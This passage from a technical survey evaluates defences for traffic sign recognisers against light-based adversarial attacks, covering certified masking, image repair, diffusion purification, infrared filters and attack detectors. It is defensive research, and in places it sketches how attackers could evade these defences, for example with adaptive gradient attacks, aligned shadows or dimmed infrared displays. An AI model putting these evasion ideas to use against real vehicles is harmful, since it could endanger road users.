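4. If all the answers with two masks match that minority answer, return it. If any of them differs, discard that minority answer and try the next.
5. If no minority answer survives, return the majority answer from the first round.

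This rule comes with a proof. Let x be the clean image and y its true class. The proof requires the recogniser f to read the clean image correctly under every pair of masks:

f(x with masks m₁ and m₂) = y for all m₁ and m₂

Call the mask that hides the patch m*. With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean one with the same mask, so the recogniser gives the right answer and keeps giving it under any second mask. A wrong answer then has no way through:

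- It cannot win in step 2, because m* produces the right answer, so the 36 answers cannot all be wrong.
- It cannot win in step 4, because one of the second masks is m*. That mask removes the patch and produces the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- It cannot win in step 5. If the majority were wrong, the right answer would be a minority answer, and m* would have carried it through step 4.

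This argument holds regardless of the pattern in the patch or what the attacker knows, so PatchCleanser is a certified defence, meaning that no attack within the stated set can change the output. Developers check each labelled test image under every pair of masks, and the share that passes is the certified accuracy. Unlike accuracy measured against a particular attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for the test images.

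### How quickly the masks grow

The masks must overlap enough that no patch can lie across the edges of two neighbours without being completely inside one of them. For a square image, Xiang and colleagues calculate the step s between mask positions and the side length m of each mask as

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

Here n is the side length of the image, p is the side length of the largest patch to cover, and k is the number of mask positions along each axis. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

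For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per axis, the stride is s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one by a single pixel fits inside the next.

The table gives the same calculation for larger patches, with the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues report for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

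| Patch side | Patch area | Mask side | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 64 pixels | 8% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 90 pixels | 16% | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 130 pixels | 34% | 65% | 20.5% |

Two 130-pixel masks in opposite corners overlap slightly in the middle and leave just over a third of the image visible. If the sign fills the cropped image, the recogniser must classify it correctly with most of it hidden. When the defence was set up for a 192-pixel patch, accuracy on clean images fell to 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes.

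Traffic signs may be harder to certify than these figures suggest. An ordinary network often misreads a sign when a mask hides a small square near the centre, so it would fail the two-mask condition on many signs even for a small patch. Training the recogniser to cope with masks can help, as in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) also focuses on training. PatchCleanser works with any frozen recogniser, but it may certify few signs if the recogniser lacks this training.

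Using fewer masks saves time but requires each one to be larger. With three positions per axis instead of six, a 32-pixel patch needs 96-pixel masks, which each hide 18% of the image. Mehrotra and colleagues reduced PatchCleanser from six masks to three for their comparison. This reduction probably explains part of their method's lead.

Certification takes up to 666 runs of the recogniser, one for each of the 36 masks and one for each of their 630 pairs. In normal use, most clean images need only the first round, which uses single masks. With 36 masks, Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

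### What the proof assumes about the attack

Developers have to specify the size, shape and number of patches before they can build the masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, treats patch size as a security parameter representing the threat level. Overestimating the size gradually lowers certified accuracy, while underestimating it removes the guarantee, because some patches will not fit under any mask. PatchCleanser is therefore not patch-agnostic, even though it uses no knowledge of the patch's pattern or position.

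The defense can be adapted to different patch shapes, as long as the developers can supply suitable masks. Xiang and colleagues proved that six rectangles are enough to cover every upright rectangle that takes up at most 1% of a 224-pixel image. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs fell from 68.2% for square patches to 49.8% for these rectangular ones. For two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%.

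Protection against K patches requires the recogniser to classify the sign correctly under every combination of 2K masks. With a set of 36 masks, two patches require 58,905 combinations of four masks. Five patches, the number of glowing ink circles that Yuan and colleagues tried, require about 254 million combinations of ten.

No choice of masks can certify a sign against a shadow that may cover either half of it. One mask must hide the left half and another the right half, so together they hide the whole sign. The proof requires the classifier to give the correct answer even then, which it could do for every sign only if all signs belonged to the same class. A half-shaded sign often remains legible, but masking discards the lettering that is still readable in the shade.

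Projections and near-infrared patterns that cover the whole sign break the assumption completely, since every masked copy still contains part of the attack. If the classifier assigns all the copies to the same wrong class, PatchCleanser returns that class in step 2, because it treats agreement as a sign of a clean image.

Small or narrow light patches are better suited to certification. A single small ink circle is close to the attack that certification assumes. A laser line diagonally across a sign alters few pixels, but the smallest upright rectangle around it is the whole image, so the usual masks do not help. Narrow masks at many angles could hide the line and leave most of the sign visible. This remains a suggestion, since Xiang and colleagues tested only upright squares and rectangles.

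Even a small light patch may break the proof's assumption that every pixel outside the masked region is identical to the clean image. A beam has a faint edge, some light scatters in the lens, and a strong light can make the camera darken the rest of the picture, as *GhostImage* found. A change of one brightness step outside the mask will rarely alter the recogniser's output, but the proof no longer guarantees that the output stays the same. Developers would need either to prove that small changes outside the mask are harmless, or to use a mask with a wide margin and show by measurement that the light stays within it.

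A certified defence can make detection worse when its assumptions don't hold. Jing and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified defence designed to stop a patch from hiding an object, on images that contained several patches. In the worst case, the score of the detector YOLOv3 fell from 65% without the defence to 29% with it.

### Certificates for several patches and for images on the road

Recent certified work has relaxed some of these limits, mostly for very small patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) presents HiCert, a method that can flag suspicious images. A test on 5,000 ImageNet images allowed either one rectangle of any proportions or two squares, with a total area of 1% of the image. Compared with one square, certified accuracy fell by less than 2% for the rectangle and less than 4% for the two squares, and false alerts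 rose somewhat.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser certifies labelled test images in advance, but a car receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* proves that a certified image with a successful patch always fails the obvious check, which is whether the answers under every pair of masks match the answer without masks. It fails because the mask that hides the patch restores the right answer, which differs from the unmasked one. The car would therefore never receive a certificate for a successfully attacked sign, even when PatchCleanser had recovered the right class.

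MRCert uses more masks to estimate how many patches an image contains:

1. If no pair of masks changes the original answer, it treats the image as clean and returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose answer stays the same when any two more masks join it. If it finds one, it assumes that this mask hides the only patch and returns the answer.
3. If that fails, it looks for two masks whose answer survives any two further masks, and assumes that there are two patches.
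4. If this fails as well, it returns the original answer.

MRCert adds one more mask to the check when issuing a certificate in step 1 or 2, so that another patch could not have changed the result. It issues no certificate in steps 3 and 4. A car could use the certificate to decide whether to accept a reading or report that no reading is available.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with real patches. Of the attacked photographs that misled the undefended network, MRCert correctly classified and certified 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. Accuracy without an attack was 81.3%. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

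Zhou and colleagues report that the two defences they compared with MRCert cannot certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or more. By the formula above, 48-pixel patches need 77-pixel masks with six positions per axis, and four of these masks can hide 47% of the image.

MRCert's certificate also assumes that the image is either clean or contains one patch within the stated size. Light covering the whole sign could make the classifier assign every masked copy to the same wrong class, as with PatchCleanser. MRCert would then treat the image as clean and certify the wrong sign.

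## Rebuilding the sign image before recognition

A front-end defence can repair the attacked region instead of masking it, so that the recogniser receives a picture of the sign as it would look without the attack. Filling in the damaged parts of a picture is called inpainting. In SafeSign, Cao and colleagues use inpainting to produce one repaired sign from several camera images.

### How SafeSign makes its training images

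A repair network needs damaged images of signs to learn from. Cao and colleagues trained a second network to damage the images rather than stage real light attacks on the road, which would have been expensive and might have disrupted traffic. They reasoned that every light patch works by disturbing the sign's normal features in some part of the image, and that artificial noise can do the same.

The damaging network, G, is a U-Net. This kind of network condenses an image into a compact form and expands it again, with direct links between the two halves to preserve fine detail. G takes a clean sign image x and outputs a noise pattern of the same size. A mask B of ones and zeros then determines where the noise goes:

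damaged image = x + G(x) × B

Cao and colleagues made the masks by dividing the image into blocks with straight lines. One line gives halves, two lines give quarters, and six lines give sixteen blocks, each 16 pixels wide in a 64-pixel image. Any combination of blocks can receive noise, so the sixteen-block grid alone allows 65,536 masks. They considered it impractical to use every possible mask and chose four patterns, with one, two, four and six lines.

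Two losses train G, and the training software makes both as large as possible. The first is the recogniser's loss on the damaged image:

L_damage = L(f(x + G(x) × B), y)

With this loss alone, G kept producing similar patterns for the same sign. The second loss therefore rewards variety. It adds up the mean absolute difference ξ between every pair of noise patterns p and q for one image:

L_variety = sum over all pairs of ξ(noise p, noise q)

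The total loss is 0.5 × L_damage + 0.5 × L_variety. An ordinary U-Net always gives the same output for the same image, so anyone rebuilding SafeSign will have to decide how to produce different patterns. Cao and colleagues mention a dropout rate of 0.5, so the variation may come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

Neither loss limits the strength of the noise. Stronger noise also makes the patterns differ more, so training favours conspicuous damage, and faint projections or soft shadows may be rare in the training data. However, G can add or subtract any colour within the chosen blocks, so its noise is more varied in colour than an attacker's light, which depends on the paint it falls on.

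### How SafeSign combines several views

A moving car photographs a sign many times, and a light patch may affect some of the images more than others. SafeSign takes several of these views, six in the recommended setting, and returns one repaired image of 64 by 64 pixels:

1. A small convolutional network extracts features from each view.
2. A component called SENet weights the colour channels. It averages each channel over the whole image, calculates a weight between 0 and 1 from these averages, and multiplies the channel by that weight. If infrared light had spoiled the red channel, for example, SENet could reduce its influence.
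3. A self-attention module compares the views with each other and merges them into one image.

In standard self-attention, each view i has three vectors, Qᵢ, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, which the network calculates from its features. The module combines the views as follows:

output for view i = sum over j of a(i, j) × Vⱼ

The weight a(i, j) is proportional to exp(Qᵢ · Kⱼ / √k), where k is the dimension of the vectors, and the weights for each view add up to 1. During training, the network can learn to give more weight to views with useful information. SafeSign then adds the results pixel by pixel.

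The training goal for the repair network S is

minimise over S: L(f(S(x₁, …, x_R)), y)

Here x₁ to x_R are the views. The training data also include clean signs, so that S learns to keep them readable.

This loss does not compare the repaired image with the original sign, so S may output any picture that f classifies correctly, even one that a person could not read. Cao and colleagues found that the features of repaired signs were almost as similar to those of clean signs as clean signs were to each other. That is reassuring, but they measured the features inside the recogniser, and another recogniser might respond differently to the same repaired image. They do not say whether they trained one repair network for all their recognisers or a separate one for each, so it is unclear whether a carmaker could train S on a substitute recogniser and then use it with a sealed component.

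### Results and ablations

Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign with three recognisers: the one-stage network YOLO5, and LeNet and GoogleNet, which classify cropped signs. They used GTSRB, a Chinese set of 6,164 images in 58 classes, and a Persian set of 16,000 images in 43 classes. They expanded the training data eightfold with eight transformations, including rotation, shearing and changes in brightness, saturation and contrast. They created the attacked test images by following the published designs of the four light attacks.

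The table shows average accuracy on attacked signs. Cao and colleagues report most of these results as differences from the complete system, and the table treats those differences as percentage points.

| System | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| SafeSign without attention | 74.8% |
| SafeSign without expanded training data | 77.1% |
| SafeSign without the variety loss | 78.8% |
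| Adversarial training on all four attacks | 80.9% |
| Complete SafeSign | 94.7% |

The complete system was nearly as accurate as the recognisers were on clean signs, where YOLO5 reached 91.2%, LeNet 98.5% and GoogleNet 97.7%. Average precision, a measure of how often the recogniser is right when it names a class, rose by 58.5 points to 90.1%.

Ablations that removed one part at a time suggest that SafeSign depends on all its parts. Without the attention module, the expanded data or the variety loss, it would have done worse than adversarial training. Accuracy also rose as the researchers increased the number of mask patterns from one to four. They tried two to ten views per input, and six were enough to reach about 95% accuracy.

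SafeSign did 13.8 points better than recognisers retrained with adversarial training, even though it had not learned from any of the four attacks used to retrain them. Some of this advantage may come from the additional images rather than from the repair, because SafeSign uses six images for each decision and an ordinary recogniser classifies one image at a time.

SafeSign also depends on a detector to find the sign first, so it cannot repair a sign that light has hidden from the detector. The tests covered only misclassified signs, not hidden ones.

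### How the true class could leak into the test

The paper describes drawing the images for each input at random from a single sign class, but it does not explain how the researchers grouped the images in the final test. If they followed the same rule, they needed to know the true class of an attacked sign to choose the other five images, and a car does not have this information.

A car could collect six images of one class by tracking a sign from frame to frame, but they would be much less varied than six random images of that class. Every frame would show the same light on the same sign, so the recogniser would tend to make the same mistake each time. Random images can show different signs in different surroundings, with the light in different places, so a digit that is unreadable in one image is likely to be readable in another.

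A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Without a defence, the recognisers read about 40% of the attacked images correctly. Suppose that the errors in the six images are independent and that no two wrong answers agree. A majority of six isn't needed in that case, because the correct class gets the most votes as soon as two images are read correctly:

1 − 0.6⁶ − 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.77

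Voting without any repair would then raise accuracy from 40% to about 77%. If the six frames were identical, accuracy would stay at 40%. In practice, some wrong answers would agree, so 77% is too optimistic. But how the images are grouped could still explain much of SafeSign's improvement.

The leak would be larger if some of the other five images were clean, because S could reproduce the sign from one of them. In the formulas, every image in an attacked group is damaged, so there is no evidence that any were clean.

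SafeSign's results for the four attacks differed by less than 1.5%. This is a surprisingly small difference, since a laser line leaves most of a sign intact but projected graffiti can cover a large part of it. The repair may work equally well against all four attacks, or the other images in each group may have supplied the missing information. To find out, researchers could make each group from successive frames of one attacked sign. They could also run the recogniser on the six original images without repair, take a vote and compare the result with SafeSign's.

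### SafeSign and the six conditions

SafeSign clearly meets only some of the conditions for a universal defence.

| Condition | Evidence for SafeSign |
|---|---|
| Nothing fitted to the attacks | Mostly met: the training noise is artificial, but the test attacks influenced the number of views |
| Frozen recogniser | Met, but training both G and S normally requires the recogniser's gradients |
| Adaptive attack | Not tested |
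| Clean accuracy | Met on the test images (average change below 0.5%), but with no separate results for ordinary shadow, glare or rain |
| Time and computing power | No running time reported |
| Physically captured images | Not tested |

The missing adaptive attack is a serious gap. S is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy of S and f could calculate gradients through both and look for a light patch d that misleads the whole system:

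maximise over d: L(f(S(A(x₁, d), …, A(x_R, d))), y)

This search uses the same patch in every view. Attackers already optimise patterns to work from several distances and angles, so they would not need a fundamentally new method.

The delay includes the time needed to collect the frames as well as the time needed to run the networks. At 30 frames per second, a camera records six frames in about a fifth of a second, but these frames are nearly identical. If the six views had to be 5 metres apart, the car would travel 25 metres while collecting them, which takes 1.8 seconds at 50 km/h.

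SafeSign has had little outside scrutiny. Cao and colleagues posted the paper on 6 September 2024 and have not revised the public version. There appears to be no journal version, independent replication or published attack on the method. *Shield-U* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar defence against patches attached to signs, which also uses one network to generate damage and an attention-based network to repair it. It reports an average accuracy gain of 50.4%. Two of the six researchers also worked on SafeSign, so the paper is not independent confirmation of the method.

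SafeSign provides some support for training on artificial damage. Its repair network trained on blocks of noise, which do not closely resemble a thin laser line or a shadow with slanting edges, yet it improved recognition under both. Removing the variety loss lowered accuracy by 15.9 points. A leak of the true class would not easily explain this drop if both versions used the same groups of images, because the leak would have helped both. More varied damage in training probably prepares a repair network for attacks it has not encountered.

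### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model can clean an image without learning from any damaged signs. Developers train such a model to remove random noise from ordinary images, and in doing so it learns what those images usually look like. DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes as the standard diffusion-based defence for images, uses a model of this kind as a front-end module:

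1. It adds random noise to the camera image: noisy image = x + σ × noise. The number σ sets the strength.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in steps, moving the image towards those in its training data.
3. The frozen recogniser classifies the result.

The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes. If σ is too small, some of those changes remain, while a large σ also removes details of the sign. DiffPure needs neither attack examples nor the recogniser's gradients, so it could work with a sealed recogniser. DIFFender, a related defence against printed patches, uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and then repaints only that region.

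In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested DiffPure on 512 GTSRB images with four types of attack. Blur smeared the image, distortion shifted its pixels, and fine noise changed each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness steps. The fourth attack placed a patch over about 5% of the image, always in the centre. LM, another diffusion-based defence, directly adjusts the image to make it more likely under the diffusion model. For adversarial training, the researchers retrained the recogniser separately for each type of attack, so its clean accuracy is an average.

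| Defence | Clean | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Fine noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Adversarial training | 90.5% | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| LM | 93.2% | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% |

Both diffusion methods worked best against fine noise, the kind of attack they were designed for. DiffPure also helped considerably against the patch, but the recognizer still misread more than half of the attacked signs. DiffPure lowered accuracy on unattacked signs by almost 6 points, so a car that reads 200 of them a day would misread about 12 more.

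None of these attacks used light. The patch results are the most relevant to a small glowing spot, but none of the results is a good guide to a shadow across half a sign.

### Why a shadow can survive and a wrong sign can appear

A purifier makes an image more like its training data. Shadows are common on road signs, so the purifier's model may assign a shaded sign as high a likelihood as a sunlit one. Removing the shadow would then do little to raise that likelihood, even if the shadow causes the recogniser to fail.

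Adding noise does not hide a broad shadow well either. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a shadow darkens 512 pixels by 0.2 each. The noise exceeds the shadow in any single pixel, but over the whole area it largely averages out:

standard deviation of the average noise = 0.5 / √512 ≈ 0.022

The shadow is nine times as strong as this average, so the diffusion model can still detect it in the noisy image and restore it. In principle, a fine adversarial pattern also leaves a trace across many pixels. But ordinary images do not contain such patterns, so the model has not learned to restore them.

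A saturated patch causes a different problem because the model has to invent what the light has erased. Its choice depends on how common each sign is as well as on what remains visible:

probability of a sign given the image ∝ how common the sign is × how well the image fits it

In an invented example, the training set contains ten times as many "50" signs as "20" signs, and the visible part of an attacked sign fits "20" twice as well as "50". The odds are still 10 to 2 in favour of "50", so a model that follows these probabilities would rebuild the sign as a "50" in 83% of cases. The result may be a sharp, natural-looking sign with the wrong number. This could be more dangerous than the damaged image, because the recogniser may be very confident in its reading and the car would have no indication that the reading was wrong.

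Nan and colleagues call this kind of change "semantic drift". When an attack changes the image heavily, images from several classes can be plausible repairs. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers often weaken an attack by smoothing the image but rarely undo the change the attack made.

### Attacks designed against purifiers

Testing a diffusion purifier against an adaptive attack is difficult because the gradients must pass through many denoising steps. A common shortcut, BPDA, calculates the gradient as if the front-end module returned the image unchanged. This works fairly well for JPEG compression and blurring, whose output resembles their input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so the shortcut gives a poor gradient. A purifier that withstands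 BPDA may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who calculates the gradient properly.

Attackers can also use a diffusion model. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists a 2023 attack on networks protected by DiffPure. After each step towards a wrong class, the attack uses a diffusion model to pull the image back towards natural images. This makes a similar purifier less likely to remove the remaining change.

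*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness. If the attacker generates an image with the defender's diffusion model and steers it towards a wrong class, the purifier has difficulty removing the change. The paper's defence blurs the image and then sharpens it with a different diffusion model. This defence performed about 10% better than an earlier purifier against such images.

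These attacks can change every pixel freely, which a projector aimed at a painted sign cannot do, so they are not proof that light can defeat DiffPure. But an attacker who uses shadows may not need such methods, since a shadow already looks natural.

### Repair with a model of the attack

Nan and colleagues tried to avoid semantic drift by telling the purifier what kind of change to look for. Their method, NAPPure, searches for a clean image x and an attack d that together explain the camera image. It minimises the sum of three terms:

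‖D(x + σ × noise) − x‖² + λ₁ × φ(d) + λ₂ × ‖camera image − A(x, d)‖²

D is the diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small when x looks natural, φ(d) is small when the attack is weak, and the third term is small when applying d to x reproduces the camera image. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the terms' relative weights. NAPPure starts with the camera image as x and an attack that changes nothing as d, then adjusts x and d in turn, usually 500 times.

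When Nan and colleagues gave NAPPure the attack type, it correctly classified 74.2% of the patched GTSRB signs, compared with 46.3% for DiffPure. Its accuracy was 86.9% against blur, 51.4% against distortion and 83.2% against fine noise, and averaged 93.8% on clean images. A version that had to consider all four attack types scored between 37.4% and 76.2%, which was 11 to 17 points lower than when the type was known, even though the true type was always among the four.

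NAPPure's accuracy depends heavily on its settings, λ₁ and λ₂. In a test with distorted signs, it ranged from 4% to 57% as these values changed. The researchers chose the values using attacked images, so NAPPure does not fully meet the condition that developers fit nothing to the attacks. They describe the attacks as white-box for each defence, but their attack formula includes only the recogniser, not the purifier, so it is unclear how well the attacks took NAPPure into account.

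A developer could try the same approach with a model of light. For a shadow or a weak projection, A(x, d) would multiply the image by a brightness map and clip the result:

A(x, d) = clip(x × d)

In this case φ(d) could favour maps with few edges. Modelling light from a glowing disc or fluorescent ink would instead require a term that adds brightness. Such a method would use some knowledge of how light behaves but would not need the position or pattern of the patch. Nan and colleagues did not test any light model, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

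Speed would be an obstacle to using NAPPure in a car. Against patches, its accuracy was 63.5% after 100 steps, 72.3% after 200 and 74.2% after 500, but only 60.7% after 1,000. If a car allowed 100 milliseconds for perception, each of 200 steps would have to finish in half a millisecond, including calculating gradients through the diffusion model. That would be very demanding for a car's hardware, though Nan and colleagues do not report running times.

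### Removing shadows directly

Shadow removal is a much simpler form of repair because a shadow mainly multiplies the brightness of the paint by a factor k. Software could proceed as follows:

1. Find the boundary between the sunlit and shaded parts of the sign.
2. Compare the same paint on both sides to estimate k for each colour channel.
3. Divide the shaded pixels by k.

In the earlier example, bright letters had a value of 210 in the sun and 84 in the shade, so k is 84 / 210 = 0.4. Dividing the shaded background of 36 by 0.4 gives its original value of 90.

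The method becomes unreliable in very deep shadow. With k = 0.01, the camera recorded the letters as 2 and the background as 1. Dividing by k gives 200 and 100, close to the original 210 and 90, but it also turns a rounding error of half a step into an error of 50 steps. Random noise is multiplied by 100 too.

Finding the shadow's boundary may be harder than correcting its brightness. Software can look for places where all three colour channels fall by similar factors, since a change of paint usually alters the colour as well. But black digits on a white speed limit sign also darken all three channels, so a poorly designed shadow remover could brighten the digits and erase the number. Outdoor shadows are also slightly blue, because light from the sky still reaches them. An attacker who knew the method could align the edge of a shadow with the sign's border or lettering, making the two harder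 to separate.

There is little direct evidence on how well shadow removal works against attackers. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of laser, shadow and neon-light attacks used adversarial training as their baseline defence. A useful test would measure whether the recogniser reads the corrected sign properly, since an image can look better to a person and still be misclassified. It would also need clean speed limit signs, to check that the software does not alter their black digits.

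Relighting could extend the same idea to weak projections by estimating the light across the whole sign and converting it to even illumination. It would have to estimate separate factors for red, green and blue, because a projector can colour each part of the sign differently. Rescaling by these factors cannot restore a saturated area, but unlike a diffusion model, it will not invent a digit there.

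## Camera filters, modified signs and evidence beyond one image

Software cannot restore lettering that light has erased from an image, but a carmaker can sometimes keep the attacking light from reaching the sensor or look beyond that image for evidence about the sign. Road authorities can also change the sign.

### Infrared-blocking filters

An infrared-blocking filter sits in front of the sensor, lets visible light through and stops most near-infrared light. The signal in each pixel then depends on the filter as well as the sensor:

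signal = gain × sum over wavelengths of (filter transmission × sensor sensitivity × arriving light)

Kühr and colleagues used lamps that emit light at 860 nanometres. If a filter passed 1% of the light at that wavelength and 90% of visible light, an attacker would need 100 times as much infrared light to produce the same signal, while the sign would look almost unchanged.

In the test by Kühr and colleagues, a filter cut the attack's success rate from 100% of images to zero, and the two networks gave the correct class with an average confidence of about 93%. A filter also adds no delay and requires no changes to the recogniser or knowledge of the pattern.

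The main drawback of infrared-blocking filters is poorer camera vision in low light, and Kühr and colleagues add that fitting them to cars already on the road may be infeasible. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), the study of infrared laser spots, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues object that the filters remove light that helps a car detect obstacles. They still recommend that companies fit filters or adopt another adequate defence.

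Many security cameras move their infrared filter out of the way after dark. In a car, this would remove the protection in dim light, when infrared attacks work best. A better compromise might be to put a filter on one of two forward cameras and use that camera for signs. The car could also compare the two images, since a bright area that appears only in the unfiltered one is probably infrared. This suggestion is untested.

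An infrared filter has to start blocking close to 760 nanometres, where human vision ends, to stop all the infrared light that people can't see. A filter that starts at 850 nanometres would let through the light from the 808-nanometre lamp that Zimmer and colleagues used.

Even an ideal infrared filter blocks only one band of wavelengths, and the same kind of attack can use another. The visible-light version of the rotating display uses the same wavelengths as the sign's own colours, so a filter that blocked it would also block the sign. The red, blue and green fluorescent materials that Yuan and colleagues examined respond best to light at 348, 360 and 430 nanometres, but an ultraviolet filter on the camera would not help because the camera records their visible glow. The retroreflective patches in *WIP* reflect the car's own headlights, and a shadow adds no light for a filter to block.

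### Detecting infrared light in the image

If a filter is not an option, software can look for the traces that infrared light leaves in the image. In the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, near-infrared light looks magenta. The brightest part of the display saturates all three colour channels and appears white, but close to it there are more very high values in red and blue than in green. Their detector uses this difference:

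1. It finds all pixels in which red, green and blue are at or near the maximum.
2. It groups neighbouring pixels of this kind and ignores very small groups.
3. It draws an enlarged box around each group and counts the pixels in the box that fall within the top five brightness levels, separately for each colour.
4. It raises an alarm if the counts for red and blue are both higher than the count for green.

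Kühr and colleagues ran the detector on more than 180,000 images from their experiments.

| Test | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|
| Stop sign, 30 cm display | 79% |
| "30" sign, 30 cm display | 78% |
| "30" sign, 20 cm display | 55% |
| "30" sign, portable 15 cm display | 98% |
| "30" sign, 10 cm display | 66% |
| Stop sign at night | 99% |
| "30" sign at night | 89% |
| Stop sign, display badly placed | 69% |

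The paper says detection declines for smaller displays, but the 15-centimetre display had one of the highest detection rates and the 20-centimetre display had the lowest. Exposure may matter more than size, since the detector did well at night, when the camera recorded stronger glare.

The method raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but these images came from the same few experimental scenes, and successive video frames are nearly identical. A real street at night also has headlights, tail lights and wet surfaces that can saturate the sensor. Many lenses produce a purple fringe around very bright lights, which could set off the same alarm. An attacker might avoid detection by dimming the display until no pixel saturates, if the dimmer light still caused a misreading. The colour difference depends on the sensor, so developers would have to calibrate the method for each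 one. Kühr and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Detecting laser grain and extra shapes

Sato and colleagues first tried PatchCleanser, the certified masking defence, against simulated infrared laser spots. On average across four combinations of sign and recogniser, it lowered accuracy from 95% to 82% on clean signs and from 29% to 4% on attacked ones. It also certified a wrong answer for 54% of the attacked signs. The masks were sized for a patch 9 pixels wide, slightly smaller than the spots, but masks for a 12-pixel patch did not help either. Sato and colleagues attribute the poor results to the masks hiding lettering that the recogniser needs. The results are direct evidence of a weakness that could only be inferred from the tests on general photographs.

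They then designed a detector based on the physics of lasers. Laser light reflected from a rough surface interferes with itself and produces speckle, a fine grain of bright and dark spots. The detector looks inside the sign's bounding box for pixels in the colours that infrared produces on that camera. For one camera, these were shades of orange in bright surroundings and violet or pink in dim ones. It then separates out the fine detail:

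fine detail = image − blurred image

If more than 1% of the examined region contains strong fine detail, the detector raises an alarm. On 75 attacked and 75 clean daytime images, it caught 96% of the attacks and gave false alarms on 2.7% of the clean signs. At night, on equally small sets, it caught 92% and gave false alarms on 6.7%. The daytime false-alarm rate is based on only two false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 9%. At 2.7%, a car that checked 200 signs a day from one image each would raise about five false alarms a day.

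Zimmer and colleagues point out that this detector would miss their own attack, because an ordinary infrared lamp does not produce strong speckle. But their pattern of squares adds many edges, so they used the Segment Anything Model, which PAD also uses, to count the separate shapes in each image. They treated an image as attacked if the count exceeded a threshold.

With a threshold of 22 shapes, the method accepted all 54 clean images taken from fixed positions and missed about 2% of the 400 attacked ones. For images taken from a moving car, the best threshold was 9, at which the method rejected 3.4% of 476 clean images and missed 25.3% of 1,158 attacked ones. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the decline to distant signs, which are harder to divide into shapes. They chose both thresholds using the same images they tested on, so the method could do worse on new roads. A usable version would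 also have to adjust the threshold as the sign grows in the image.

Shape counting is unlikely to work against other light patches. A shadow or a plain bright disc may add only one or two shapes, while an ordinary sign with several words already contains many. Yuan and colleagues propose no detector for fluorescent ink and recommend detailed road maps instead. A carmaker could run several detectors side by side, but each would add false alarms, and an unfamiliar kind of light could get past all of them.

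### What a car should do after an alarm

An alarm indicates that a reading may be wrong but does not provide the right one. The rarer attacks are, the less the car should rely on an alarm. If one sign in 100,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 2,800 would be real at the daytime rates that Sato and colleagues measured. With a detector that caught 80% of attacks and had Kühr and colleagues' false-alarm rate, about one alarm in ten would be real.

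The car should discard the reading if

probability of an attack after an alarm × cost of a wrong reading > cost of discarding a good reading

If using a wrong reading does 100 times as much harm as discarding a reading, the car should discard the reading when one alarm in ten is real, because the expected harm is 10 (0.1 × 100) if it keeps the reading and 1 if it discards it. When only one alarm in 2,800 is real, the expected harm of keeping the reading is about 0.04, so the car should keep it. An alarm from a weak detector is therefore only a reason to check more frames, another camera or a map.

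If the car discards a reading, it can still use any part of the sign that the light has left intact. An eight-sided outline identifies a stop sign in most countries even when the word is unreadable. For a speed limit sign, the car could keep the lower of the previous limit and the map's limit, and tell the driver that it could not read the sign. A driverless car could slow down gradually, but it should not brake hard, because the attacker may be trying to cause sudden braking.

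Attackers could also deliberately set off alarms with a light that would not have caused a misreading, so the car's response to an alarm has to be safe even if someone triggers it repeatedly. The car should save the images, since the attacker can switch off the light and leave no other evidence.

### Changing the sign

Optimised patterns can also help a recogniser. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (2022), Wang, Yin and colleagues designed printed patterns that make an object easier to classify when the image is noisy or someone has attacked it. In the notation for attacks, the aim is roughly to choose a pattern p for each class that makes the loss small instead of large:

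minimise over p: average over disturbances d of L(f(A(x + p, d)), y)

The pattern goes on or around the object, and the recogniser itself is unchanged. Wang, Yin and colleagues designed the patterns to work with several networks and report average accuracy gains of more than 20%.

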